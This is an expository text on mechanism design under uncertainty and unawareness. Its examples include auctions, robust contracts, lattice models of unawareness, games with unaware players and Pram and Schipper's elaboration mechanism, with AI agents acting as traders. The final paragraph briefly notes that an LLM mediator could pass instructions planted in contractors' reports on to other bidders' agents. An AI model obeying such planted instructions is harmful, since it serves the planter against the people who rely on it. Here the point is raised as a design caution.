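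Doing without beliefs means giving up some surplus. In Rowan and Celine's case, with his value and her cost each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, the midpoint procedure achieved 84% of the possible surplus. But their agents could find the right offers only if they knew those probabilities and expected each other to use them. A fixed price of $50, which each side can accept or refuse, requires no such knowledge. At that price, they trade a quarter of the time, with an average surplus of $50 per trade, and achieve 75% of the possible surplus. Giving up nine percentage points seems reasonable if the agents' beliefs are uncertain, though someone still has to choose a sensible price.

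### Explaining a new mechanism through an old one

A designer can try to reuse knowledge that participants already have, instead of removing the need for common knowledge. *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (Feffer and Tokarski, 2026) studies when bidders who understand one mechanism can work out how to behave in another. Its motivating example is Chile's public procurement of medicines, in which suppliers may face hundreds of auctions with slightly different rules.

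Two mechanisms are strategically analogous if relabelling the actions and values in one reproduces the trade-offs in the other. For example, a first-price auction with a $5 reserve price is analogous to one without a reserve price. A bidder who values the item at $12 can gain at most $7 in the auction with the reserve, so she can choose the bid she would make without a reserve if she valued the item at $7, then add $5.

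She also has to lower everyone else's value by $5. If values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20, they now run from −$5 to $15, and bidders with negative values stay out. Against one such rival, a bidder whose lowered value is $7 should bid about $2.04. Adding back the $5 gives a bid of about $7.04 in the new auction. If she halved the $7 and added $5, she would bid $8.50. She can reuse the method of working out the bid, but not a rule of thumb such as bidding half her value.

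Adding an entry fee to a free auction changes a bidder's problem more fundamentally. With a reserve price, she should enter whenever her value exceeds it. With a fee, she also has to consider how likely the others are to enter. In a second-price auction with two possible bidders and a $1 fee, a bidder who expects the other always to enter should do so only if her value is at least $6.32. In equilibrium, each enters if her value is at least $4.47, because she expects the other to stay out below that value. Having to predict entry is a further drawback of using fees to deter false names. However, auctions with different positive fees pose analogous problems, so bidders would need to learn the new problem only once.

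Small details of procurement rules matter in the same way. Suppose a buyer scores suppliers on quality and price. If the price score falls by the same amount for each extra dollar, auctions with different weights on price are analogous. They aren't if the price score is the lowest bid divided by the supplier's own bid, unless the suppliers have equal quality. Take two suppliers with quality scores of 1 and 0.5. With a 20% weight on price, the weaker one scores at most 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and always loses, because the stronger one gets 0.8 for quality alone. With a 50% weight, the weaker supplier can win.

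Feffer and Tokarski prove that if an equilibrium of the first mechanism is common knowledge, and it is also common knowledge that everyone reasons by the analogy, then the corresponding equilibrium of the second mechanism is common knowledge too. The designer therefore needs to explain only how the rules correspond, not how to bid. But the theorem still assumes a lot of common knowledge, and LLMs may fail to recognise the correspondence, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when Zhu and colleagues reworded the second-price rule.

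### Paying an agent whose options are unknown

So far, the designer has known what participants can do, but a principal who hires an expert or delegates to an AI agent often doesn't. Gabriel Carroll's 2015 result is about a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions but wants a guarantee that holds whatever else the agent can do.

Suppose Celine hires a company whose AI agents sell goods for her. She knows of one method, which brings in $50 or $150 with equal probability and costs the company $16. If she pays the company 40% of the revenue, this method earns it $40 on average, or $24 after costs. The company may know other methods, but it will use one only if that leaves it at least $24 on average. Its 40% share must then average at least $24, so revenue must average at least $60, and Celine keeps at least $36 on average. She can work this out without knowing the other methods.

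A bonus gives Celine a weaker guarantee. Suppose she pays $80 if revenue reaches $150 and nothing otherwise, which also averages $40 with the known method. The company might know a free method that brings in $150 just over 30% of the time and nothing otherwise. It would prefer that method because it would keep slightly more than $24 on average, but Celine would average only about 0.3 × $70 = $21. No size of bonus would guarantee her more than about $22. Carroll proved that no contract has a better guarantee than the best fixed share, which is 40% in this example.

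The proof assumes that neither revenue nor the agent's pay can fall below zero. Suppose the company discovers a free method that brings in $150 half the time and otherwise costs Celine $1,000, perhaps through a fine for false advertising. The company earns $30 on average, which is more than $24, so it uses this method. Celine loses $455 on average. The fixed share aligned their interests only when there were gains, because the company pays none of the fine.

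UK AISI asks which mechanism is best for the principal when making such harm less likely also makes the agent less useful. One approach is to limit the possible damage. Suppose Celine could cap her loss at $50, and the company could choose a gamble between that loss and $150 in revenue. Even the worst such gamble that the company would prefer to the known method would leave her about $6 on average. A spending limit can cap losses from an agent's purchases, but it can't cap a fine that arrives after the sale.

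## Unawareness: possibilities an agent has not conceived of

Celine knew that the sales company she hired might have methods she couldn't list, so she could choose a contract that allowed for them. Someone who has never thought of a possibility has no reason to look for a contract that allows for it. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes this condition as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information.

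*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) illustrates unawareness with the sale of a firm. The firm is worth 100 as it stands. An innovation would add 10 to its value and a lawsuit would subtract 10. The owner knows a lawsuit is possible but has never thought of the innovation, while the buyer knows the innovation is possible but has never thought of the lawsuit. Suppose each event has an independent probability of 1/2. The buyer then values the firm at 105 and the owner values it at 95, while someone who had thought of both events would value it at 100.

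### Four attitudes to a lawsuit

Unawareness is easy to confuse with other attitudes the buyer might have. One way to tell them apart is to consider how she would respond if the owner offered to bear the cost of any lawsuit for a fee of 1.

| The buyer's attitude | Her value for the firm | Her response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: she doesn't know whether there will be a lawsuit | 100 | She accepts, because the risk costs her 5 on average |
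| Probability zero: she is certain there won't be one | 105 | She refuses, because the protection is worth nothing to her |
| Unawareness: she has never thought of one | 105 | She needs a new estimate, because the offer has made her aware |
| Awareness of unawareness: she suspects she has overlooked something but can't say what | 105, adjusted by a guess | She needs a new estimate, but had already allowed for a surprise |

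Probability zero and unawareness lead to the same price, but Schipper's *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) separates them using null events. Roughly, an event is null for someone if changing what they would receive in that event never changes their choices. For a buyer certain there won't be a lawsuit, the lawsuit is null but its absence is not. She would pay 90 for a ticket that pays 100 if nobody sues. For an unaware buyer, the lawsuit and its absence are both null, because nothing she considers depends on either. This would be hard to test on a real buyer, since offering her the ticket would tell her about lawsuits.

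### Why the usual model of knowledge rules it out

Aumann's model of knowledge groups together the states of the world that an agent can't tell apart. In this model, an agent that doesn't know a fact always knows that it doesn't know it. But if the buyer knew that she didn't know whether there would be a lawsuit, she would already have thought of the possibility.

Economists tried to fix this by letting agents draw too few conclusions from what they observe. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) illustrates the idea with Sherlock Holmes's assistant, Watson. If a man breaks in, the dog barks, and if a strange dog gets in, the cat howls. One night both animals are silent, so neither got in, but Watson doesn't infer this from the silence and still considers all three cases possible. He doesn't know whether there was a burglar. He also doesn't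 know that he doesn't know, because he can't rule out the case in which the dog barked and he knew there was one.

That looks like unawareness of the burglar, but the model has an absurd consequence. Watson is unaware of the burglar only in the state where nobody broke in, so the model treats "Watson is unaware of the burglar" and "nobody broke in" as the same event. Since Watson can think about the possibility that nobody broke in, the model implies that he can also think about his own unawareness of the burglar.

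Dekel and colleagues proved that no model of the standard kind avoids such problems. Write K(E) for the set of states in which the buyer knows E, U(E) for those in which she is unaware of E, ¬ for "not", and Ω for the set of all states. The simplest version of their result uses four conditions:

- *Plausibility*: if she is unaware of E, she doesn't know E, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it. U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)).
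- *KU introspection*: she never knows that she is unaware of E in particular. K(U(E)) = ∅.
- *AU introspection*: if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
- *Necessitation*: she knows anything that is true in every state. K(Ω) = Ω.

Let W be the statement "the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit". The proof shows that W can never be true:

1. Suppose W is true. By AU introspection, she is unaware of W.
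2. By plausibility, she doesn't know that she doesn't know W.
3. By KU introspection, there is no state in which she knows W. "She doesn't know W" is therefore true in every state.
4. By necessitation, she knows that she doesn't know W, which contradicts step 2.

The same argument works for any event, so she is never unaware of anything.

Dropping necessitation doesn't help much. An unaware buyer would then fail to know a statement that is true in every state. That statement follows from every other statement, so if she knows whatever follows from what she knows, she can't know anything. Dekel and colleagues also tried a much weaker condition, which requires only that someone who is aware of rain knows that "if it rains, it rains". But this is also true in every state, so in the model it is the same event as "she doesn't know W". A buyer who is unaware of the lawsuit would therefore have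 to be unaware of rain and everything else.

The trouble comes from combining two assumptions. The first is that every statement is either true or false in every state. The second is that an agent who knows one statement also knows any other that is true in exactly the same states. Dekel and colleagues argue that dropping the first is at least as natural as dropping the second, even though the first looks harmless. The states in a standard model describe both how the world might be and how the agent thinks it might be. If the buyer has never thought of a lawsuit, her own picture of the world should not specify whether one occurs.

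### State spaces with different vocabularies

Heifetz and colleagues therefore use several sets of states, called spaces, which differ in what they can describe. Modelling the sale of the firm requires four spaces.

| What the space can describe | Its states, with the firm's value |
|---|---|
| Innovation and lawsuit | Both (100), innovation only (110), lawsuit only (90), neither (100) |
| Innovation | Innovation (110), no innovation (100) |
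| Lawsuit | Lawsuit (90), no lawsuit (100) |
| Neither | A single state (100) |

The spaces form a lattice, which means that any two have a smallest space that can describe everything in both and a largest space limited to what they share. For the innovation space and the lawsuit space, these are the top and bottom rows of the table. Each state has a less detailed version in every less expressive space. For example, "innovation only" in the top space becomes "innovation" in the innovation space and "no lawsuit" in the lawsuit space.

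The true state is always in the top space, but the buyer considers only the two states in the innovation space. The statement "there is a lawsuit" is neither true nor false in those states, so she doesn't know it and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. She doesn't believe anything false, whereas a buyer who was certain that there would be no lawsuit would be wrong if one happened.

This blocks step 4 of the impossibility proof. "She doesn't know W" is true in every state that can describe the lawsuit, but it has no truth value in the innovation space. Necessitation applies only to statements that are true in every state of every space, so it no longer implies that she knows she doesn't know W. She can know that there either will or won't be an innovation without knowing anything about lawsuits. Heifetz and colleagues proved that their model satisfies all of Dekel's conditions.

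The bottom space is needed to describe what the buyer and the owner think about each other. The buyer realises that the owner hasn't thought of the innovation. Because she hasn't thought of the lawsuit, she assumes he sees a firm worth 100, and he assumes the same of her for the corresponding reason. The lattice is an outsider's description that neither of them could write down. An analyst who had also never thought of the lawsuit would leave it out.

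### Trade between people who have overlooked different things

At a price of 100, the buyer and the owner each expect to gain 5. But the sale creates no surplus, because the firm is worth the same to whoever owns it, so any gain to one side is a loss to the other. Each thinks the other is indifferent and therefore willing to trade. Both are willing in every state of every space, so their willingness is common knowledge.

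According to the no-trade theorem, this shouldn't happen between people with a common prior. *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2013) showed that a common prior doesn't rule out such trades when the traders can be unaware of different things. The buyer and the owner are rational, and their probabilities agree wherever they can describe the same events. But the standard theorem also assumes that everyone has the same list of possible states, and these two don't.

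Heifetz and colleagues also proved that part of the theorem still holds. With a common prior, it can't be common certainty that both sides strictly prefer to trade. (Common certainty is like common knowledge, but requires only that everyone assign probability 1 to the fact, to everyone else's doing so, and so on.) In the example, the buyer strictly prefers to trade, but the owner thinks the buyer is indifferent.

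Meier and Schipper (2014), in *Speculative Trade under Unawareness*, extended this result to infinitely many states. They point out that even a tiny transaction cost therefore rules out this kind of speculation. Suppose each side pays a fee of 1. The buyer would still like to buy at 100, but she thinks the owner would get 99 for a firm worth 100 to him, so she should expect him to refuse. At a price of 102, she would expect him to accept, but he thinks the firm is worth 100 to her, so he should expect her to refuse to pay 103 in total. At any price, at least one of them should expect the other to refuse.

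A puzzled trader may conclude that the other side has thought of something she hasn't. Meier and Schipper describe an argument by Simon Grant and John Quiggin that people should conclude this even when nothing puzzles them, because they have been surprised before and can see that others notice different things. They might then avoid speculative trades as a precaution. But the no-trade result doesn't depend on such suspicions. Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung proved a similar result whether people are all certain they have overlooked something or all certain they haven't. In their model, people are unaware of objects, such as a type of mould, rather than events, such as the mould killing bacteria. Their *Object-based unawareness* also uses the model to justify the legal doctrine that courts should interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it.

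These results show that unawareness could cause speculation, but not how much real speculation it causes. Heifetz and colleagues mention the huge volume of currency trading, which traders' mistakes or different priors could also explain.

### Games with moves that a player hasn't thought of

Unawareness also creates problems for Nash equilibrium. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) starts from a game with the payoffs below. The story about Ada and Ben is added here. Ada's agent can accept a standing deal or ask Ben's agent for a new offer. Ben's agent can respond with a routine offer or a bundle of goods that suits both principals better.

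| Ada's agent | Ben's agent | Ada's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the standing deal | Has no move | 1 | 1 |
| Asks for an offer | Makes a routine offer | 0 | 2 |
| Asks for an offer | Offers a bundle | 2 | 3 |

In one Nash equilibrium, Ada's agent asks and Ben's agent offers the bundle. But this equilibrium doesn't predict what Ada's agent will do if it has never thought of bundles. It would ask if it knew the offer was coming, but it can't consider that possibility, so it expects to gain nothing by asking and accepts the standing deal.

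Halpern and Rêgo replace the single game with several augmented games. An augmented game is an ordinary game tree that also records, at each move, which courses of play the player who moves is aware of. The full model contains one tree for an all-knowing observer and one for each game that some player might believe it is playing. It also specifies, for each move in each tree, which of these games the player who moves believes it is playing.

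For example, suppose both agents have thought of the bundle, but Ada's agent thinks there is a probability p that Ben's agent hasn't. The observer's tree is the game in the table. The tree that Ada's agent has in mind begins with a chance event that determines whether Ben's agent is aware of the bundle. If Ben's agent is unaware, it has in mind a third tree without the bundle, and it assumes that Ada's agent has the same tree in mind.

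A strategy normally covers every situation a player could face, but no player can plan for a situation it hasn't conceived of. Halpern and Rêgo therefore give a player a separate strategy for each game tree it might believe in. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, each of these strategies is a best response, within its tree, to the strategies the other players use there. In effect, Ben's agent is a different player when it is aware than when it is unaware. Halpern and Rêgo proved that every game of this kind has a generalised Nash equilibrium. Their proof combines all the trees into one large standard game.

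If Ben's agent would offer the bundle when aware of it, asking for an offer gives Ada 2(1 − p) on average, so her agent asks only if p is below 1/2. At p = 0.6, asking is worth only 0.8, so her agent accepts the standing deal. Ada and Ben then get 1 each instead of 2 and 3, although both agents know about the bundle. For any p, the concept also allows an equilibrium in which Ada's agent never asks because it expects a routine offer even from an aware agent. This equilibrium is less convincing because an aware agent would do better by offering the bundle if asked.

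### Suspecting that something is missing

Ada's agent may suspect that Ben's agent has a further response without knowing what it is. Halpern and Rêgo represent this by adding a "virtual move" to the tree that Ada's agent has in mind, with a guess about its outcome. If Ada's agent guesses that the unknown response would gain Ada 1.5 and Ben more than 2, it should ask for an offer. If it guesses that Ada would gain only 0.5, it should accept the standing deal. The guess may be completely wrong, and the move may not exist. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to a chess program, which looks a few moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is.

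KU introspection allows an agent to suspect that she is unaware of something. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2018) gives the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows that the specialist has thought of useful things that she hasn't, but she can't name one, or she would already have thought of it. The paper's logic can express the statement "she knows that there is something she is unaware of" without implying that "there is something in particular that she knows she is unaware of". *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* (Schipper, 2022) adds statements of this kind to the lattice model.

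A standard model could account for unawareness by including a state called "something else", with its own probability and value. If the buyer of the firm thinks there is a 20% chance of an unknown problem that would cost 10, she lowers her value from 105 to 103. That adjustment may be all she needs to choose a price, without a special model of unawareness.

However, a buyer who considers such a state already suspects that she has overlooked something, so the model doesn't describe a buyer without that suspicion. It also leaves out what each side has overlooked. The buyer's "something else" is a lawsuit and the owner's is an innovation, so treating them as one event would be a mistake. When the buyer learns about lawsuits, she has to divide her 20% between lawsuits and whatever else she may have missed, and her earlier probabilities don't determine the split. A virtual move has some of the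 same limits, but it belongs to one player's tree, while the observer's tree still contains the real move. An analyst can therefore study what happens when the player discovers that move.

### When undercutting teaches a rival to undercut

Even a slight suspicion that the other side is unaware can change how a game is played. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, the only equilibrium outcome is for both players to defect in every round. As Halpern explains, the last round is like a one-shot game, so both defect. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Yosef Feinberg showed that a small chance of unawareness can support cooperation in such a game.

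For example, suppose the two bike sellers' agents each choose to ask either $55 or $65 each week for exactly 52 weeks. Each earns $12.50 a week on average if both ask $65, and $7.50 if both ask $55. If only one asks $55, it earns $15 and the other earns nothing. Celine's agent thinks there is a 3% chance that the rival has never thought of asking $55. Such a rival asks $65 every week until it sees an ask of $55. It then realises that it can do the same, and both ask $55 from then on.

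Suppose also that a rival that knows about the lower price always asks $55. Celine's agent could do the same, or it could start at $65 and stay there until the last week unless the rival undercuts it. If the rival is aware, Celine loses $7.50 in the first week by starting at $65. If the rival is unaware, she loses $2.50 in the first week but gains $5 in each of the next 50 weeks and $7.50 in the last, for a total gain of $255. With a 3% chance that the rival is unaware, her expected gain is 0.03 × $255 = $7.65 and her expected loss is 0.97 × $7.50, or about $7.28, so her agent should start at $65.

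An aware rival then has a reason to ask $65 too, because Celine's agent will keep its price high only as long as the rival does. Prices can therefore stay high until near the end, even if both agents knew about the lower price all along.

High prices alone don't show that agents were unaware of price cuts. Halpern offers another explanation for cooperation. To defect only in the last round, a player must keep count of the rounds. If using memory reduces a player's payoff even slightly, and players care less about later rounds, counting isn't worthwhile in a long enough game. Unawareness is also unlikely to explain GPT-4's high prices in the experiments of Fish and colleagues, because whenever they asked the model, it replied that undercutting usually increases sales.

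### Whether an LLM can be unaware

If asked, an LLM trained on many texts about lawsuits will answer that a firm can be sued. But it might still agree on a price for a firm without considering that possibility. The distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge, which Halpern and Rêgo's logic builds on, helps describe this case. An agent knows something implicitly if it is true in every state the agent considers possible. Explicit knowledge also requires awareness, which the logic leaves open to interpretation. Awareness might mean being familiar with the terms involved, or being able to work out the answer in the time available.

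Whether an LLM is aware of lawsuits depends on what awareness means. Almost any LLM is familiar with the term, but it may not take lawsuits into account in the current negotiation. A checklist in the prompt could fix that, but only for possibilities that its writer has thought of. An LLM can also lack a concept altogether, for example if someone invents a new kind of fraud after its training ends. Searching for more facts about familiar kinds of fraud might not reveal the new one, and the agent wouldn't know what else to look for.

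Stock warnings make it harder to tell what an LLM has considered. An agent may write that it could have overlooked some risks, but this is evidence of awareness of unawareness only if the agent acts on it, for example by lowering its offer or asking for a warranty.

Some experiments by Fish and colleagues bear on this indirectly. GPT-4 agents set lower prices when the prompt reminded them of the effect of undercutting, which they already knew. Without the reminder, the agents may have known this fact but not considered it. However, the two prompts differed in other ways, and a reminder can also suggest what the user wants. A similar reminder changed the bids in their first-price auctions, where the prompts differed in only one phrase. That makes a difference in attention more plausible, but the phrase could still have hinted at what the user wanted.

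A more direct test could use the sale of the firm. Two groups of LLM buyers would receive the same documents, which would state the probability and cost of a lawsuit. Only one group's prompt would list lawsuits among the things to consider. If buyers take the lawsuit into account without this reminder, the two groups should offer about the same price. Since the documents determine what the firm is worth, researchers could also check whether the reminder corrected the price or made buyers exaggerate the risk.

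## Mechanisms for participants with different awareness

Market participants who have thought of different things could learn from each other, but they need a reason to share their ideas.

The problem is most obvious when a client buys something complicated. In 2024 three US agencies proposed to ban reverse auctions, in which sellers compete to offer the lowest price, for complex construction work. A common argument is that negotiations use contractors' expertise and auctions waste it. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) designs auctions that include an exchange of expertise.

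### Why an ordinary auction isn't enough

Suppose two contractors, Farah and Greg, bid to lay foundations beside a railway station. The groundwork would cost Farah $90,000 and Greg $100,000. Only Farah has thought of unexploded wartime bombs. Making the site safe would cost her $45,000, because she would have to hire specialists. Greg employs such specialists and could do it for $10,000. The whole job would cost Farah $135,000 and Greg $110,000.

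The client holds a reverse second-price auction, in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. The contract covers only the groundwork, and the client pays the cost of any extra work. Farah wins and receives $100,000. When her workers find a bomb, the client pays another $45,000. The job has cost $25,000 more than if Greg had done it.

The revelation principle suggests asking everyone to report their type, which here is a full list of their costs. But Greg can't report the cost of something he hasn't thought of. The client could add a line for bombs to the bidding form only if she had thought of them herself, and the form would then make Greg aware of them too. She also can't specify in advance who wins after every possible report, because some reports will mention things she has never thought of. In Pram and Schipper's solution, she commits to a general property of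 the outcome that a court could check afterwards, such as giving the job to whoever is cheapest once everything mentioned is taken into account.

Farah has a reason to keep quiet. Even the statement "there may or may not be bombs here", which contains no information because it is true of any site, would prompt Greg to include his low clearance cost, and Farah would lose the job and her $10,000 profit. If the winner had to bear the cost of surprises, she would gain nothing by hiding the hazard, because mentioning it could only raise Greg's bid.

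Under either kind of contract, a firm has reason to hide an idea that would lower a rival's costs. Pram and Schipper give the example of a Lockheed engineer who in 1975 found a Soviet mathematician's method for calculating how visible a surface is to radar. The discovery led to the first stealth aircraft. The US military kept the designs of Lockheed and its rival Northrop secret from each other. Pram and Schipper ask whether the military might have done better to show Northrop the technology and compensate Lockheed.

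### Reporting in rounds

Their *dynamic elaboration mechanism* would work as follows for the foundations:

1. Each contractor reports its costs as it sees them. Farah lists $90,000 for groundwork and $45,000 for bombs. Greg lists $100,000 for groundwork.
2. A mediator announces every item that anyone has mentioned. The announcement doesn't need to include the costs.
3. Each contractor prices all the items on the list. It can add new items but can't change the prices it has already given. Greg adds $10,000 for bombs, and Farah repeats her report.
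4. The mediator and the contractors repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes anything. The job then goes to the contractor with the lowest total.

If everyone is honest, this takes at most three rounds of reports, and in the last one they only repeat themselves.

The pooled list can be longer than any participant's own list. In one of Pram and Schipper's examples, one contractor has thought of items *a* and *b* and bids 64, while another has thought of *b* and *c* and bids 67. After the announcement, both price all three items, and their bids rise to 80 and 86.

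### Paying someone to speak up

Greg now wins the foundations job with a bid of $110,000 and is paid $135,000, the second-lowest bid. The client also pays Farah a reward because she alone was first to report everything on the final list. The reward equals the most that a contractor in her position could have lost by speaking up. Suppose everyone knows that groundwork costs any contractor between $85,000 and $105,000. A silent contractor could then earn at most $20,000, and one who speaks up might earn nothing, so the reward is $20,000.

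| In thousands of dollars | Without elaboration | With elaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | Farah | Greg |
| Actual cost of the job | 135 | 110 |
| Client pays | 100 + 45 = 145 | 135 + 20 = 155 |
| Farah's profit | 10 | 20 |
| Greg's profit | 0 | 25 |

The reward exceeds the $10,000 that Farah gave up. A reward based on her own reported costs could be smaller, but it would give her a reason to misstate them. The reward also differs from the $25,000 by which the cost fell. Pram and Schipper show that participants would not always report honestly if they were simply paid for the effect of their awareness on total welfare.

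The outcome is efficient, but the client pays $10,000 more than before. If a third contractor could do the groundwork for $105,000 and clear the bombs for $15,000, Greg would receive only $120,000, and the client's total bill would fall to $140,000.

If Greg had thought of the bombs too, both contractors would have mentioned them in the first round. The client would then have paid no reward, because a reward goes only to a contractor who reports something before anyone else. An agreement to keep quiet would be unstable, since Farah could earn $20,000 instead of $10,000 by breaking it.

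The same idea works when people bid for goods. In another of Pram and Schipper's examples, one bidder values an item at 2 and the other at 1, but only the first has thought of something that would raise the second's value to 3. In an ordinary second-price auction, the first bidder wins, pays 1 and gains 1. If he spoke up, he would lose the item. Under the new mechanism, if he speaks up, the second bidder wins, pays the usual price of 2, and also pays him a reward of 1. The first bidder gains 1 either way, so he has no reason to hide what he knows. In general, participants make the usual VCG payments and share the cost of any reward that goes to someone else.

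### What the theorems guarantee

Pram and Schipper prove that honest and complete reporting is *conditionally dominant*. This means that at every point in the process, reporting this way is at least as good for a participant as anything else they can think of doing from then on, whatever the others do. Ordinary strategy-proofness would require Greg to plan at the start for a round about bombs, which he hasn't thought of yet. Like strategy-proofness, conditional dominance doesn't depend on what participants believe about each other.

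The outcome is efficient given everything the participants have thought of between them. If none of them has thought of bombs, the mechanism won't reveal the hazard.

Efficiency is harder to achieve here than in an ordinary auction because Farah's report changes Greg's estimate of his own costs. Mechanisms usually can't guarantee an efficient outcome when one participant's private information affects another's value. Pram and Schipper avoid this problem because participants can hide awareness but can't exaggerate it. Farah can leave out the bombs, but Greg can't report a hazard he hasn't conceived of. A large enough reward therefore makes full disclosure worthwhile.

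The rewards don't create a deficit, because the other participants pay for them. One version of the mechanism never needs outside money, and the procurement auction balances because the client pays for everything. Pram and Schipper conclude that unforeseen contingencies don't justify deficits. The client's bill can still be high, as the foundations example shows.

No honest contractor can lose money by taking part in the procurement auction, but an unaware bidder can lose money in the version for selling goods. Suppose an item seems to be worth 1 to one bidder and 3 to another, but the second bidder knows of something that makes it worth 2 to the first and only 1 to himself. The first bidder expects to lose the auction and pay nothing. Once the second reveals what he knows, she wins, but she has to pay 1 for the item and 2 as his reward, a total of 3 for something worth 2 to her. A bidder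 who suspected that she had overlooked something might therefore refuse to join.

Such suspicions could also weaken the incentive to report items. In the proof, each participant considers only rivals who have thought of nothing outside the participant's own list. The contractors with items *a*, *b* and *c* would each expect a reward for reporting two items, but neither gets one because neither list is complete. A contractor disappointed in this way might keep quiet next time, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

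### An expert with a veto

A client may have only one expert to ask and no separate way to pay for ideas. In *Iterated Revelation*, Piermont (2023) considers a broker who knows about exchange-rate risk and an investor who has never thought of it. The exchange rate is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The table shows what each asset is worth to the broker and the investor.

| Asset | Investor, favourable rate | Investor, unfavourable rate | Broker, either rate |
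|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The investor knows only the average values, which are 2, 3 and 1, so he chooses B. If the broker told him about exchange rates, he would choose A when the rate is favourable and B when it isn't. His average payoff would rise from 3 to 5, but the broker's would fall from 2 to 1, so the broker doesn't tell him.

In Piermont's solution, the investor commits to B unless the broker agrees to replace it. After the broker tells him about exchange rates, the best proposal she will accept is C when the rate is favourable and B when it isn't. The investor then gets 4 on average and the broker gets 3. (A 2024 draft of the paper names A and C instead, but by its own payoffs that would give the investor only 2.) The process continues until the broker rejects a proposal or reveals nothing new.

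The broker can earn more by revealing things slowly. Suppose the investor has never thought of B either and starts with A. If the broker reveals everything at once, she gets 1 and the investor gets 5. If she mentions B first and exchange rates later, she gets 3 and he gets 4.

Piermont proves that any mechanism that gets the expert to reveal everything they know is equivalent to one of this kind. If the client can't make a binding promise, no mechanism can guarantee full disclosure. A politician drafting a law, for example, is unlikely to give a scientific adviser a veto over each new draft. In general, no mechanism can guarantee efficiency either when each side has thought of things the other hasn't. Pram and Schipper can handle that case because they allow participants to pay each other.

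### Contracts that leave things out

The party that writes a contract may prefer to leave out contingencies that the other party hasn't thought of. *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (Filiz-Ozbay, 2011) studies an insurer that has thought of more risks than its customer. The insurer can mention the additional risks in the contract, but in some equilibria it deliberately omits some of them.

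As an example of the motive, suppose Farah is the only contractor and the client values the foundations at $150,000. If Farah doesn't mention the bombs, she can charge $150,000 for the groundwork and make a $60,000 profit. The client later pays another $45,000 for clearance, bringing her total to $195,000 for foundations she values at $150,000. If Farah mentions the bombs, the client will pay at most $150,000 for the job including clearance, and Farah's profit falls to $15,000.

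Von Thadden and Zhao (2012) examine a similar choice when the person signing the contract hasn't thought of everything she could do. A complete contract gives her more options, but it may then have to pay her to choose the right one. Suppose an employer can pay a flat wage of 40. An employee who has never considered slacking produces 110 out of habit, so the employer earns 70. An employee who has considered it produces only 30, which costs the employer 10. A contract with a bonus for effort makes everyone aware of the choice and earns the employer 50 per employee. If a share *u* of employees is unaware, the flat wage earns

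70u − 10(1 − u) = 80u − 10

on average, which is more than 50 if *u* is above three quarters. Von Thadden and Zhao find that this pattern reinforces itself. When few people are unaware, the best contracts spread awareness, and when many are, the best contracts keep them unaware.

Delegation can make the problem worse. According to Lei and Zhao, in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, a less aware investor tends to let an expert choose from a larger set of projects, which gives the expert more reason to keep the investor unaware.

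But some informed parties gain by disclosing what they know even without a reward. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper), a buyer hasn't thought of all the costs a supplier might have. Some suppliers tell her about some or all of the missing possibilities before she offers a contract. A supplier whose costs are higher than any she has imagined may need to tell her, because otherwise she might not offer enough to cover them.

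### When competition brings the omission out

Filiz-Ozbay also finds that competition makes customers more aware if the insurers have all thought of the same risks. The foundations example suggests why. Suppose Greg has thought of the bombs too, and the client negotiates with both contractors instead of holding an auction. If neither mentions the bombs, Farah wins by charging just under $100,000 for the groundwork. Greg can do better by telling the client about the bombs and offering to do everything for $130,000. He would earn $20,000, and she would pay less than the roughly $145,000 she would end up paying Farah.

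This works only if Greg has thought of the hazard and can profit from mentioning it. If clearing the bombs also cost him $45,000, his total cost would be $145,000, compared with $135,000 for Farah. Telling the client wouldn't win him the job, so he would have no financial reason to do it.

A client who has thought of a hazard can ask every contractor about it and treat silence as a bad sign. She can do neither if the hazard hasn't occurred to her, so one contractor that mentions it can make it much harder for the others to hide it.

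### Practical limits and AI agents

The elaboration mechanism always ends because Pram and Schipper assume a finite set of awareness levels. Real descriptions have no such limit. A contractor could mention bombs, then bombs under the north wall, then bombs under the north wall in wet weather. Honest contractors would still finish in three rounds, but dishonest ones could prolong the process.

Contractors might also mention irrelevant things to earn a reward. In an example from the *Supplementary Appendix to "Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness"* (Pram and Schipper, 2025), one bidder values an item at 1 and another values it at 2. The first adds to his report that there may or may not be life on Mars, which affects nobody's value but earns him a reward of 1 at the other bidder's expense. Pram and Schipper therefore modify the mechanism so that it pays no reward for statements that change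 neither the possible outcomes nor anyone's value for them.

Invented hazards are harder to handle. If Farah falsely suggests that the soil may be toxic, Greg has to put a price on dealing with it. In the model, he immediately knows the correct price, which might be zero, but in reality he may have to pay for a soil test. If he adds a safety margin instead, Farah might win a job that he could do more cheaply. Pram and Schipper acknowledge that investigating a new possibility can take substantial effort and leave this for later work.

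The mediator's job is also demanding, because he has to recognise that "ordnance" and "unexploded bombs" are the same item and judge whether one report covers everything in another. To set the reward, he needs to know which costs and profits are possible, even for items he has only just heard of. An LLM might be good at matching descriptions, but its errors would affect who gets paid. If it forwarded the contractors' own words, it could also spread instructions planted in them to every bidder's agent, so it should announce the items in its own words.

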